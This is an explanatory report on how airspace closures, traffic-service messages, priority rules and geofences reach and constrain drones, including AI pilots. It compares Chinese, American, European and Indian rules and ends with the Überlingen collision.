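Ordinary delivery drones would normally fall into a lower category, to which section 92.687 doesn't apply. Their remote pilots have a duty instead of a power. They must immediately stop a BVLOS flight if it endangers other aircraft or people and property on the ground, or if it can't continue as planned. Over an empty field, that probably means landing. But an immediate landing on a busy road could hurt someone, so flying to a safe site might be a better way to end the flight. CCAR-92 requires most pilots to prepare an emergency plan with landing places before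 take-off, which supports the reading that a pilot can stop a flight by diverting to a safe site.

An operator could argue for a wider power under Article 58 of the Interim Regulations, which applies the Civil Aviation Law and the basic flight rules wherever the regulations are silent. The argument would be that a captain's emergency powers in those texts extend to a remote pilot. It would be unwise to design an AI pilot that depends on this argument. It is safer to describe each fallback action in the flight application. For example, if the air traffic body has approved a procedure for landing at the nearest prepared site when the battery is nearly flat, the drone can follow that procedure without relying on a right to disobey.

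### What came into force in 2026, and what remains a draft

The revised Civil Aviation Law took effect on 1 July 2026 (Yang, 2026, *政策解读：新《民用航空法》施行*), but it did not replace the drone rules. On the same day, the Ministry of Transport's *通用航空运营许可程序规定* (2026), a rule on licensing general aviation companies, directed commercial drone operators to the Interim Regulations and CCAR-92.

The revision strengthens central control. In *关于《中华人民共和国民用航空法（修订草案）》的说明*, the transport minister, Liu (2026), presented the first draft to legislators as a way to improve safety and support the "low-altitude economy", China's term for business that uses the air near the ground. A legislative committee later added a clause that lets the national air traffic body manage all airspace and make rules for its use. Airports must also be able to detect and counter drones. Liu described a new power for captains to act in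 special circumstances, but it concerns disruptive passengers and doesn't help a drone that has to leave its route.

On 11 August 2026, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) published a draft revision of the detailed air traffic rules that includes new provisions on drones, according to Unmanned Airspace's *China proposes new air traffic management rules, including unmanned aircraft* (2026). Consultation closed on 11 September. The draft is not binding unless the authorities adopt it, so operators should not program an AI pilot to treat it as settled law.

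Two mandatory technical standards have applied since 1 May 2026. One stops a drone from working until its owner has registered it, and the other requires it to report its identity throughout the flight. Since that date, manufacturers have had to build the reporting function into new drones, and CAAC receives the data on its national platform, according to LexisNexis' *CAAC Requires Newly Manufactured Drones to Be Equipped with Operational Identification Transmission* (2026). Huanqiu's *民航局发布两项无人机强制性国家标准* reports that China had more than two million registered drones in 2024, with as many as 26,000 in the air at once.

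Identification helps an authority find the operator of a drone that is in the way. It doesn't carry orders back to the aircraft, though it may later. *Civil Unmanned Aircraft System Operational Identification Progress in China*, a paper for a meeting of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, sets out China's plans to study the use of identification data in air traffic control.

City rules add local contacts and procedures. The Shanghai Municipal Transportation Commission's consultation draft, *上海市民用无人驾驶航空器飞行安全管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）*, would have the city's transport department coordinate demand for airspace and the police help manage flight applications. The city has since issued final measures, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *City unveils rules to regulate UAV flight* (2026). These may divide the work differently, so operators need to check them. Shenzhen has enacted regulations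 to promote its low-altitude industry, which CTILS's *China's Civil Aviation Law Revisions for Low-Altitude Economy* (2026) groups with similar measures in Guangzhou, Suzhou and Wuxi. City measures can't exempt a drone from the national duty to obey the air traffic body.

### Prior approval compared with the American approach

China relies more than the United States on prior approval and central supervision, and less on the operator's own responsibility. The difference is one of degree, since Article 25 of the Interim Regulations also makes the operator primarily responsible for safety, and most American BVLOS operators still need a waiver. The Chinese approach exposes many conflicts before take-off, and the authority knows in advance who is flying and how to reach them. It is also slower and less flexible. CTILS describes approvals for low-risk urban flights as complex and slow, and reports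 that only 40% of Guangdong's airspace is suitable for low-altitude flight, with little of it where demand is concentrated. An American operator with a waiver can usually change a route on the day without asking anyone, which suits deliveries ordered minutes before take-off. But the American authority depends more on each company to read the notices, plan around them and pass on urgent instructions, and some companies will do this badly.

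## How drone traffic management sends and ranks instructions

A traffic service can do much of the checking and relaying that American rules otherwise leave to each drone company. Several services, some run by competitors, may cover the same city, so they need a common way to exchange information. The standards body ASTM International published one in 2021, the *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (F3548-21). European guidance names it as a possible way to comply with the U-space rules, according to ASTM (2023).

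The standard applies only where operators agree to use it or a regulator requires it. It covers strategic separation, which keeps drones apart by arranging their flight plans. Other systems handle last-moment avoidance.

### One flight from plan to landing

Before a flight, the drone operator's software sends its traffic service an *operational intent*, a plan made of overlapping blocks of airspace, each with an earliest entry time and a latest exit time. The operator makes the blocks larger than the drone's path to allow for steering and navigation errors, so a drone that holds its course well can reserve less space.

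The service then looks for other nearby plans in a shared index, which ASTM calls the discovery and synchronization service. The index holds only each plan's rough location and the contact details of the service managing it, so the drone's service gets the full plans directly from those other services. Because the index uses a coarse map, it always finds real overlaps but sometimes flags plans that are only close together. Each plan has a version number that changes with every edit, which prevents a service from checking against an old copy.

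Two plans conflict if a block in one touches a block in the other while their time ranges overlap. For example, one drone might reserve a street crossing from 10:04:00 to 10:04:40 and another from 10:04:30 to 10:05:10. Their plans conflict for ten seconds, even though the drones might never come close. Delaying the second drone slightly would remove the conflict. The standard requires services to detect conflicts but lets them choose how to find a clear route.

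A plan with no forbidden conflicts becomes *Accepted*. It becomes *Activated* when the operator tells the service that the flight is about to start. Neither state gives legal permission to enter the airspace, and the standard does not cover that permission.

During the flight, the service compares the drone's position reports with its plan. If the drone leaves its blocks, or the reports stop for too long, the plan becomes *Nonconforming*. Losing the radio link can therefore make the plan nonconforming even if the drone is still flying its route. Operators may use other detection methods, such as a monitor on the drone, if the authority approves them.

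The service then adds blocks covering where the drone might go, even if they overlap other plans. It alerts nearby services, which can ask for the drone's live position. The plan can return to Activated once the drone is back inside it or has a new plan without forbidden conflicts. If the drone stays outside too long, its plan becomes *Contingent*. The operator's staff or software can also declare this state as soon as they know the drone can't follow its plan. A Contingent plan can only move to *Ended*.

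InterUSS, an open-source project for traffic services, tests these rules automatically. In its published report, the index rejected attempts to create a plan directly in the Nonconforming or Contingent state and allowed the normal move from Accepted to Activated. These results confirm that the software follows the rules for changing states, but they do not show how quickly an alert reaches a drone.

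An AI pilot told to leave a closed area will often have to depart from its plan. If there is time, the operator's software should first get a new plan that avoids other drones, so the flight can continue normally. If there isn't, the software can declare the flight Contingent and share the drone's route to safety. This means abandoning the delivery, but it gives other operators more time to react than waiting for the service to notice the departure would.

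### When a more important flight needs the same airspace

Each plan has a priority level, and a lower-priority flight has to plan around a higher-priority one. ASTM leaves regulators to decide which flights belong at each level and whether plans at the same level may overlap. If overlap is allowed, both operators receive a notice when their plans overlap. Otherwise, the plan filed first takes precedence.

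Suppose a medical drone's operator files a higher-priority plan at 10:03 that crosses the route of the delivery drone already in flight. The medical drone's service finds the delivery plan through the index but doesn't have to avoid it. The delivery drone's service receives notice of the new plan and alerts its operator, who then has to change the delivery flight, perhaps by slowing the drone down, turning it back or sending it around the medical flight.

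If the delivery drone were still at the shop, its service could not activate the plan until the forbidden conflict was gone. Once the drone is in the air, the services can send alerts, but only the operator or the AI pilot can control the aircraft. If the operator can't find a clear route, the standard leaves the problem to tactical avoidance "or some other form of arbitration", and defines neither.

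The delivery operator has to give way to the medical flight because a regulator ranked medical flights higher. The medical company itself has no authority over the delivery drone, so an AI pilot shouldn't treat every message from another company's service as an order. It needs to know the other flight's priority and who was entitled to assign it. Otherwise, a competitor could clear its own route by labelling a grocery delivery as urgent.

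The first-filed rule has a similar weakness. A company could reserve popular routes early and leave its competitors to plan around them. The 2021 standard doesn't require fair access, but it does require services to log information that could help ASTM write such a requirement later.

ASTM expected to add some of these features gradually. According to an interview about the standard published by Wing (2020), the working group's approach was to start with basic coordination and closures, then add priority flights and negotiation between services. The 2021 edition includes priority levels. ASTM says it began a revision in February 2023 covering priority and preemption, negotiation and fairness. Of these, preemption, in which an important flight displaces one already planned, matters most for a drone in the air.

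### How a closure reaches a drone in flight

The standard treats a closure as a type of *constraint*, which is information about a volume of airspace for a stated time. A constraint may keep out some or all drones, or it may only inform them. An authority decides who may create constraints. A new closure then reaches a drone in four steps:

1. The authorised body enters the closure in a traffic service that manages constraints.
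2. That service registers it in the shared index and notifies other services with plans in the area. It also notifies services that have subscribed to updates there.
3. Each service finds its customers' affected plans and alerts their staff or software.
4. The operator decides what each drone should do and sends the order.

The standard covers the first three steps. It lets services send the alert as a text message, an email, a symbol on a screen or a message between computers. When forty drones have 90 seconds to leave, only a message between computers is likely to be much use.

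ASTM deliberately avoids the word "conflict" when a plan overlaps a constraint, because some constraints restrict nobody. Under the standard, the service only has to make the operator aware of the closure, and the operator's staff are responsible for complying with it. The authority's restriction legally bars the drone from entering, and a geofence may physically stop it if the drone has received the new boundary, but the standard itself does neither.

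Every second spent relaying the closure reduces the distance a drone can cover before it begins. In the forty-drone case, suppose that each drone can fly at 25 metres per second and heads straight for the nearest edge when its order arrives. If the whole chain takes *d* seconds, a drone can cover 25 × (90 − *d*) metres in the time left. The circle has a radius of 2,000 metres, so for delays between 10 and 90 seconds, the share of the fleet still inside when the closure begins is:

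(1 − 25 × (90 − *d*) / 2,000)²

The share is squared because the drones left inside occupy a smaller circle around the centre. With a delay of up to 10 seconds, all forty can leave. With a 30-second delay, two or three are still inside, and with a 60-second delay, about sixteen are. These figures are optimistic because they ignore acceleration, wind, tethered parcels and other traffic.

The forty drones may also get in one another's way as they leave. They form 780 possible pairs, most of them too far apart to matter, but software has to find the ones close enough to conflict. An operator could prepare exit routes in advance and send the new plans to the traffic service at the same time as the orders to the drones.

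The rescue helicopter may be missing from this system. The standard covers crewed aircraft only when someone creates a constraint around their flight. Without one, drones have to detect the helicopter by other means. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) found that most American waivers for flight beyond visual line of sight rely on receiving position broadcasts from crewed aircraft. At one company GAO visited, staff watch those broadcasts in an operations centre and can direct drones away.

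### Europe makes the traffic service issue permission

European law gives traffic services a stronger role. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) covers airspace that member states designate as U-space and has applied since 26 January 2023, according to the *Easy Access Rules for U-space* (2024) from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

Every U-space provider must offer four services: identifying drones over a network, supplying airspace limits, authorising flights and reporting nearby traffic. Operators must obey any limits that member states set for particular zones.

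An operator must request authorisation before each flight. Under Article 10, the provider checks the request for overlaps with authorised flights and for airspace restrictions. If the provider accepts the request, it tells the operator how far the drone may stray from its plan. The operator must then ask the provider to activate the authorisation and wait for confirmation before take-off. These steps resemble the ASTM states, but the legality of the flight depends on them.

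Article 10 gives priority to special operations, which include police and customs missions, search and rescue, medical flights and firefighting. Requests with equal priority are handled in the order they arrive. As in China, priority depends on the task, so a private company flying a medical mission may qualify. A delivery company can't gain priority by promising its customer faster service.

After take-off, the provider still has to check existing authorisations against new restrictions and information about crewed aircraft, particularly those in an emergency, and amend or withdraw authorisations where necessary. A closure therefore changes the drone's permission as well as informing its operator. The operator has to prepare contingency procedures for getting the drone out of the area if the provider withdraws permission, and make them available to the provider.

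Member states may also require *conformance monitoring*, which checks whether a drone is keeping to its authorisation. If it strays too far, the provider alerts the drone's operator, other operators nearby, other providers and air traffic services. The other operators then have to decide for themselves how to avoid a collision.

Where U-space lies inside controlled airspace, controllers can also change its size during flights, which is known as *dynamic airspace reconfiguration* (Article 4). If crewed aircraft need more room, controllers can temporarily reduce the area open to drones. A companion regulation, 2021/665, requires air traffic services to coordinate with U-space providers. The controller's decision binds drone operators but reaches them through their providers, so it can be delayed in the same way as a closure.

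When EASA consulted on guidance for the rules, 201 of the 2,056 comments on the main regulation were about reconfiguration. Only the risk assessment for U-space areas and the flight authorisation service received more.

A third regulation, 2021/666, requires crewed aircraft in U-space to make their positions electronically visible to providers unless air traffic control is already handling them. Europe has therefore settled who pays for transmitters, at least in U-space, while pilots and drone companies in the United States still disagree about it.

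### Advice, permission and command

The same message can be binding in one place and advisory in another. An AI pilot that follows American practice in Europe might treat a change to its permission as mere advice.

| Message | Under the ASTM standard alone | Under U-space law |
|---|---|---|
| Plan accepted | A shared record of the plan | Permission to fly, with conditions |
| Flight activated | A change in the plan's state | A condition of permission to take off |
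| Higher-priority flight | Notice of a conflict that the operator must resolve under the regulator's ranking | A reason for the provider to favour that flight when granting permission |
| New closure | Information; any duty to leave comes from the authority's restriction | A limit on permission, which the provider must amend or withdraw if necessary |
| Nearby drone off its plan | Advice | A warning; the operator must act to avoid a collision |
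| Drone area reduced by controllers | Information, if sent as a constraint | A binding limit on permission |

None of these messages specifies a particular manoeuvre. A controller who wants one drone to descend immediately has to give a separate instruction through whatever channel the controller and operator have agreed on. An order to leave an area can be just as binding, but it lets the operator or AI pilot choose how to leave.

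An operator's software should label each message with its legal force and the body that issued it before passing it to the AI pilot. Naming the traffic service isn't enough, because one service carries several kinds of message. The AI pilot also needs evidence that the label is genuine.

### Part 146 and the private messenger

In the United States, traffic services currently have much narrower approval. A provider needs a letter of acceptance from the FAA tied to specific waivers, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) proposes to regulate these services under Part 146 and drone flights beyond visual line of sight under Part 108.

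Part 146 would require providers to obtain a certificate and a separate authorisation for each service they offer, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. These services include resolving overlaps between plans and monitoring whether drones follow them. FLYING Magazine reports that the FAA would classify providers as air agencies, the category that includes flight schools. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) expects most flights under the new rules to need a provider.

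The traffic-service industry broadly supports Part 146. In Unmanned Airspace's *The FAA's BVLOS NPRM*, Ganjoo, of the provider ANRA, calls it "the missing regulatory link" because it would make providers accountable for the services drones depend on. A national certificate could also save providers from seeking acceptance again for each customer's waiver.

Commercial UAV News lists airspace constraints among the information that Part 146 providers would supply. Drones could then receive public restrictions mainly through a private company. Certification would test whether the company can relay them reliably, but their legal force would still come from the authority, so the airspace would remain closed even if the company lost or delayed the message.

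The FAA's draft allows the same company to be both provider and operator, while China forbids this for separation services. A company in both roles could profit from delaying a closure until its deliveries finish, or from interpreting priority rules in favour of its own flights. An independent provider has a weaker version of the same incentive, since drone operators are its customers.

Deliberate delay is probably less likely than an ordinary software failure. If the same computers handle deliveries and airspace closures, a single fault could both send the drones into a closed area and block the warning. But an operator that supplies its own service knows its aircraft well, and its messages pass through one fewer company.

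The ASTM design limits the damage a biased provider can do. Each service can find a closure through the shared index and get its details from the service managing it, so one operator's service can't normally hide the closure from competitors. But that service can still fail to send the closure to its own drones, and much of the risk would then fall on the rescue helicopter's crew, who didn't choose the provider.

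The FAA could let operators run their own planning service while requiring them to get closure information from an independent source. The standard already allows a service to provide only closure information. An operator could send that feed to both the supervisor and the AI pilot without passing it through the delivery software. A second feed would cost money and might occasionally disagree with the first. But a false alarm usually means a lost delivery, while a missed closure could endanger a helicopter crew.

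Operators and providers should also record when each message arrived and when they passed it on. After a near miss, investigators could use these records to tell whether the authority issued an airspace closure late, the provider delayed passing it on, or the AI pilot did not follow it.

### What shared operations have measured

Traffic services already handle delivery flights around Dallas, where companies and federal agencies have been developing and testing the services in the North Texas Operational Evaluation. GAO, which visited the area, reports that the FAA sets the rules and the companies coordinate flights through their service providers.

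The operations near Dallas show that competing companies can use traffic services in the same airspace, but they provide much weaker evidence about sudden closures. Neither the FAA nor the companies appear to have published how long a closure notice takes to get from an authority to a drone there, or how often it arrives too late.

A safety analysis for the ASTM standard estimates that coordinating plans reduces the probability of a mid-air collision by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000. The benefit depends mainly on how many drones take part and how often they leave their plans. An urgent closure can make a whole fleet leave its plans at once, so the estimate may not hold when the drones most need protection. The analysis also covers only one part of collision risk and doesn't establish that any particular operator is safe.

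A useful trial would issue closures without warning and time each stage until every affected drone had started to respond, because an average delay would hide the worst cases. Suppose each of forty drones has a 95% chance of receiving its order within five seconds, independently of the others. The chance that all forty receive it in time is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, and on average two will be late. In practice the delays would often be linked, because a single server failure could hold up every message. Trials should therefore include failures of the provider and the radio network as well as normal operation.

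Companies also disagree about how much to settle before take-off. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that Wing and the helicopter manufacturer Robinson differ over strategic deconfliction, which is planned before the flight, and dynamic deconfliction, which is done as traffic develops. Planning ahead gives everyone a predictable route, but it can't anticipate a rescue helicopter with 90 seconds' notice. With dynamic deconfliction, drones can respond to the helicopter, provided they receive reliable information and don't all choose the same escape route.

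NASA researchers have proposed *digital flight rules*, under which aircraft would share their positions and intentions and use automation to keep themselves apart. These rules would exist alongside the current visual and instrument flight rules, and could reduce the need for a controller to direct each aircraft. They are still a proposal, so an operator can't rely on them to let an AI pilot choose its own route against a controller's instruction.

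## How geofences restrict a flight, and where they fail

A geofence can keep a drone out of a closed area if it is part of the software that controls the aircraft, whereas a traffic service can tell the operator about the closure but can't enforce it. Some geofences keep a drone within its permitted area, as the one in Skydio's waiver does, and others keep it out of places such as airports and prisons. In both cases the software stores a boundary, checks where the drone is, predicts whether it will cross the boundary, and responds.

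### From a line on a map to a stop command

The boundary of a geofence is usually a circle, stored as a centre and radius, or a polygon, stored as a list of corner points. It also needs upper and lower height limits and, for a temporary closure, start and end times. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) points out that how well a geofence works depends on how well its shape matches the site. An outline that is too large keeps drones out of places where they may legally fly. The paper tests a tighter outline, the α-shape, as an alternative to the usual polygon.

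To test whether a drone is inside a circle, the software compares its distance from the centre with the radius. For a polygon, it can draw a straight line from the drone to a point well outside the polygon and count how many sides the line crosses. The drone is inside if that number is odd.

A drone's position arrives as separate readings, so the drone could cut across a corner of the fence between two readings without either one falling inside. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) describes monitoring software for autonomous aircraft that checks for this by drawing a line from the previous position to the current one. If that line is y = m₁x + b₁ and the line along one side of the fence is y = m₂x + b₂, they meet at x = (b₂ − b₁) ÷ (m₁ − m₂). The drone has crossed that side only if the meeting point lies both on the stretch it has just flown and on the side itself.

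By then the drone is already over the boundary. To act earlier, the software can calculate the time left by dividing the drone's distance to the boundary by its speed towards it. An example fence in *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) uses the drone's position, speed and GPS accuracy, and sets a minimum of five seconds for the time left.

A geofence can respond in stages. *EU H2020 Gauss project. Geo-Fencing Software System* (2019) describes software that first shows the operator a yellow warning, then shows a red "STOP" and generates a stop message for the drone's flight controller. The software looks for restricted areas within a cone ahead of the drone, so it could miss one to the side if a crosswind is pushing the drone towards it.

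*GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) describes a smoother response, in which speed and height both fall to zero at the boundary. The paper reports no overshoot for starting speeds from 5 to 50 metres per second. A real drone can match this only if it can brake as hard as the formula requires. It would also land at the boundary, which is a bad place if the boundary follows a road.

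### How much room a drone needs to stop

A fence has to act while the drone still has room to stop:

distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) + position error

The delay is the time between the drone measuring its position and starting to brake. If the stop command comes from the ground, the delay includes radio transmission time. The position error is the furthest the drone might be from its measured position.

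A drone flying at 20 metres per second, with a delay of 2 seconds and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, travels 40 metres before it starts braking and another 50 metres while it brakes. It needs 90 metres of room to stop, or 100 metres if its position could be wrong by 10 metres. The table leaves out position error and compares the stopping distance with the distance the drone would cover in five seconds at full speed.

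| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total needed | Distance covered in 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 12.5 m | 32.5 m | 50 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 50 m | 90 m | 100 m |
| 30 m/s | 60 m | 112.5 m | 172.5 m | 150 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a fixed warning time that is long enough for a slow drone becomes too short for a fast one. For this drone, a five-second warning is too short above 24 metres per second. The software should calculate braking distance from the drone's actual speed and allow for a tailwind or a heavy parcel that weakens the braking.

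A fixed buffer also wastes airspace. A square site 200 metres across with a 100-metre buffer on every side keeps drones out of a square 400 metres across, four times the site's area. If the buffer shrinks as a drone slows down, a drone moving at 5 metres per second can safely come within about 13 metres of the boundary, plus its position error.

### Warnings, blocks and locks

Geofences also differ in how much choice they leave the operator. The drone manufacturer DJI used to have all the main types. DroneDeploy's *No Fly Zones / Restricted Areas* lists them as restricted zones, authorisation zones that a user could unlock, and two levels of warning zone.

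A warning is useful to a pilot at the controls. On a drone nobody is steering, it has no effect unless a supervisor reads it in time or the operator's software turns it into a command. A block works without either, but it can also stop a flight the authority has approved.

A geofence that the operator can unlock alone gives little protection against the operator's own unlawful order. If someone else must approve the unlock, an urgent flight may have to wait for a reply.

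### Why DJI replaced its blocks with warnings

DJI, the world's largest drone manufacturer, introduced geofencing in 2013. According to Fortune (2015), its drones compared their GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the user through an app and would not enter restricted airspace.

On 13 January 2025, DJI stopped blocking flights in its no-fly zones in the United States. DJI (2025) announced that its apps would show FAA data instead of the company's own zones, and that former no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones". The operator now gets an alert and decides whether to continue the flight. DJI had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier.

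The company's main practical reason was delay. DJI explained that a pilot could get instant FAA approval to fly near an airport through an automated system called LAANC, but still had to wait for DJI to review a separate request by hand. DJI's airport zones followed an international template that did not always match the FAA's map. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, said that about half of American urban areas lie in controlled airspace, so even a roof inspection could need both approvals (DroneXL, 2025). He added that the fence would never have stopped a "bad actor", who could get round it by disabling GPS.

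China's CCAR-92 requires small and larger drones to carry a geofence, and the FAA required one in Skydio's later waiver. DJI's argument that no regulator had made geofences compulsory in the decade since it introduced them is therefore too broad, but the company is right that American rules for ordinary small drones put the responsibility on the operator.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had made aviation safer, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). Engadget also raised a concern about drones under 250 grams, whose users can switch off the broadcast that identifies them. With no geofence and no broadcast, these drones can enter restricted areas more easily, and police have less information to help them find the pilot.

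A DJI drone of that size had damaged a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles a few days before the change. The blocks were still in place then, so the collision, which critics cited, is weak evidence for keeping them. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* reports that the drone flew inside the closure around the Palisades fire, and that DJI's geofence needed a live connection for such temporary restrictions.

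DJI says there is no evidence that the European change increased risk, but it gives no accident figures. Schulman has some support from the FAA, which judged in its proposal on fixed sites that most people who fly drones near sensitive places don't realise the danger and would change their behaviour if they did (FAA, 2026). A warning will be enough for many of them, but a block also stops those who miss the warning.

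On 17 November 2025, DJI began turning its remaining no-fly zones worldwide into warnings, and it planned to close its unlocking service in early 2026 (DJI, 2025). The company describes its map as advisory and no substitute for official data. A fleet operator that buys these drones can't count on DJI to stop an AI pilot at a boundary, so it has to supply its own blocking geofence.

### India's "no permission, no take-off"

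India tried to make drones check for permission before taking off. The government banned civil drones in 2014, then in 2018 launched an online platform called Digital Sky and the "no permission, no take-off" system, Swarajya recounts. Under this design, a drone cannot take off without a digital permit, according to Aviation World's *Indian Drone Ecosystem*.

When data are missing, a DJI drone would fly into a closure that its map lacked, whereas an Indian drone that had not received a permit would stay on the ground. The Indian design is safer when a message gets lost, but a failure of the platform would ground lawful flights too, including rescues. The design also does nothing about a closure that begins after take-off, so it would not have helped the forty drones once they were over the city.

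The system reached few aircraft. The regulator provisionally accepted 22 models from 16 manufacturers, based on the manufacturers' own declarations, and issued 41 registration numbers, according to a paper for ICAO's 41st Assembly. New rules in 2021 left the feature "to be notified in future", with six months for industry to comply, according to Vikaspedia, a government-backed information site. A National Law Review article on those rules found no mandatory safety features at the time. The platform was still delayed in December 2024, according to Business Standard's *Clearing the way for air taxis* (2024).

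The requirement could return under a draft drone law that the government published in September 2025. The Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Inviting comments/suggestions on the "Draft Civil Drone (Promotion and Regulation) Bill, 2025"* (2025) allowed two weeks for comments. Once enacted, the law would replace the 2021 rules, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates. *Draft Civil Drone (Promotion and Regulation) Bill 2025*, a summary by the exam-coaching company Vajiram & Ravi, lists mandatory safety and security features among the draft's provisions.

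Forty-one registrations are too few to show whether the design prevents unlawful flights. India's problem was practical, because a drone that needs a digital permit is useful only if a working platform can issue one.

### American restrictions around fixed sites

The FAA's May 2026 proposal would restrict more airspace by law without requiring drones to carry a geofence. A new Part 74 would let the owners or operators of certain permanent sites request an *unmanned aircraft flight restriction*. A new § 91.134 would prohibit drones from flying there in violation of the restriction unless Part 74 allows it. The FAA took comments until 6 July, and sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026) still described it as a proposal that month.

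Only critical infrastructure in sixteen sectors, including energy, chemicals, transport and emergency services, would qualify. Refineries, some amusement parks, rail facilities and state prisons could apply. A site would have to show that it needed the restriction for safety or security, and have equipment to receive drones' identity broadcasts. The FAA estimates that about 125,000 sites may meet the minimum thresholds, but assumes in its cost estimate that just over 9,000 would obtain a restriction.

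Each restriction would have to stay within the site's property lines and would normally reach up to 400 feet (122 metres). It would last for up to five years and apply either year-round or for up to 290 consecutive days a year. The FAA would publish each request for at least 30 days of comment, so an operator could plan around these areas long before a flight.

The rules on entry differ between two kinds of restriction:

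| | Standard restriction | Special restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect an eligible site with a demonstrated need | Protect a site facing a credible threat, with federal backing |
| Who may enter | Qualified operators under Parts 91, 107, 108, 135 or 137 | The government agency responsible for the site, and anyone with both its permission and FAA approval |
| Main conditions | Broadcast identity, cross as quickly as practicable, notify the FAA and the site | Whatever the agency and the FAA require |

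A delivery company with the right certificate could therefore cross a standard restriction after notifying the site manager, who could not refuse entry. If a refinery's manager phoned the company and told its drone to leave, that would not be an authority's instruction, although the company might still choose to comply. For a special restriction, a refusal from the responsible agency would be binding.

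The FAA considered banning hovering and landing inside standard restrictions, but proposed the time limit instead so that a drone could still pause for other traffic. An AI pilot could hover to avoid a collision, but waiting there for its next delivery would probably break the rule.

The FAA calls the restriction a "virtual no trespassing sign". It would create no physical or electronic barrier and give the site no new power to jam or seize a drone. Manufacturers could load the FAA's public database into their geofences. But if they copied only the boundaries of the restricted areas, the geofences would also block operators the rule allows in.

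### When the fence and the instruction differ

Outdated data can make a geofence too weak or too strict. If a drone loses its connection before it receives notice of a wildfire closure, its geofence won't cover the closed area. If it misses the message that the closure has ended, it may keep avoiding airspace that is open again. Storing an end time with the closure partly solves this, but that time will be wrong if the authority reopens the area early or extends the closure.

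A geofence with a correct boundary can still fail if the drone has the wrong position. The RTLola software raises an alarm when position data are too old or the measured speed jumps suddenly, either of which may mean that the fence check is unreliable. Measuring height from the take-off point can also cause errors. For example, a drone limited to 60 metres above the ground may show a height of 55 metres while flying over ground 10 metres lower than its take-off point. It is then 65 metres up and in breach, although its software shows it below the limit.

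A new fence can also trap a drone that is already inside. Suppose the operator's system loads the rescue helicopter's closure while all forty drones are in the circle. A test that checks only for crossings triggers when a drone is about to cross the edge on its way out. If the programmed response is to stop, the drone brakes and hovers in the airspace it was supposed to leave. A test that checks whether each drone is inside would detect all forty at once, but stopping or landing them immediately would be little better.

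The fence needs a separate rule for drones that are inside when it switches on. It should let them follow an exit route and block each one from re-entering once it has left. The operator can block drones still outside as soon as the notice arrives, 90 seconds before the closure begins, because an operator may always be stricter than the authority.

A geofence is hardest to justify when it blocks a rescue flight that the operator wants and the authority has approved, because only the manufacturer's stored boundary then prevents the flight. Wayne Baker, who works with emergency services for DJI, described a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather, when there was no time to get permission from the company. DJI has no documented case in which such a delay caused a death, but one could.

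A geofence has only the authority of the instruction it copies, and it can differ from the instruction in force because the copy is old, its shape is imprecise or it leaves out who may enter. For each boundary, the operator should store who issued the restriction, when it applies, any exemptions and when the boundary was last updated. If an approval then arrives for airspace that the fence still blocks, the software can check whether the approval is newer than the boundary and covers this flight, and an authorised person can unlock that part of the fence without switching off the rest.

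## Emergencies, collision avoidance and the right to deviate

A drone about to hit a helicopter has to avoid it, even if the only safe maneuver crosses a geofence or breaks a controller's instruction. Regulators have faced the same problem with airliners, whose collision avoidance systems can contradict the controller. Their rule is that pilots follow the system, and two encounters between airliners, in 2001 and 2002, show why.

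*A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Riedel, 2025) explains how the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works. TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out their height, distance and closing speed. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives roughly the time left before the aircraft meet. As that time runs down, TCAS first warns of traffic and then issues an *avoidance command* (officially a "resolution advisory"), such as "climb" or "descend".

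### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last 50 seconds before the collision in their *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

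| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands a climb, just as the crew begins to descend | TCAS commands a descent, and the crew obeys about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction and the crew acknowledges it | |
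| 21:35:10 | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew tells Zurich about its TCAS descent |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands a faster climb, but the crew keeps descending | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the controls, then pushed forward again after the controller repeated the instruction to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

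The Boeing had descended 1,110 feet before the collision. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would have passed well below it. The controller was trying to create a gap of 1,000 feet and didn't know that TCAS was already creating one, because the Boeing's crew didn't report its descent until 23 seconds after the TCAS command.

Always obeying the latest instruction wouldn't have helped. The Tupolev's crew received orders to descend, climb, descend and climb again within 35 seconds, and an AI pilot that followed each in turn would have stayed close to the Boeing's height for longer.

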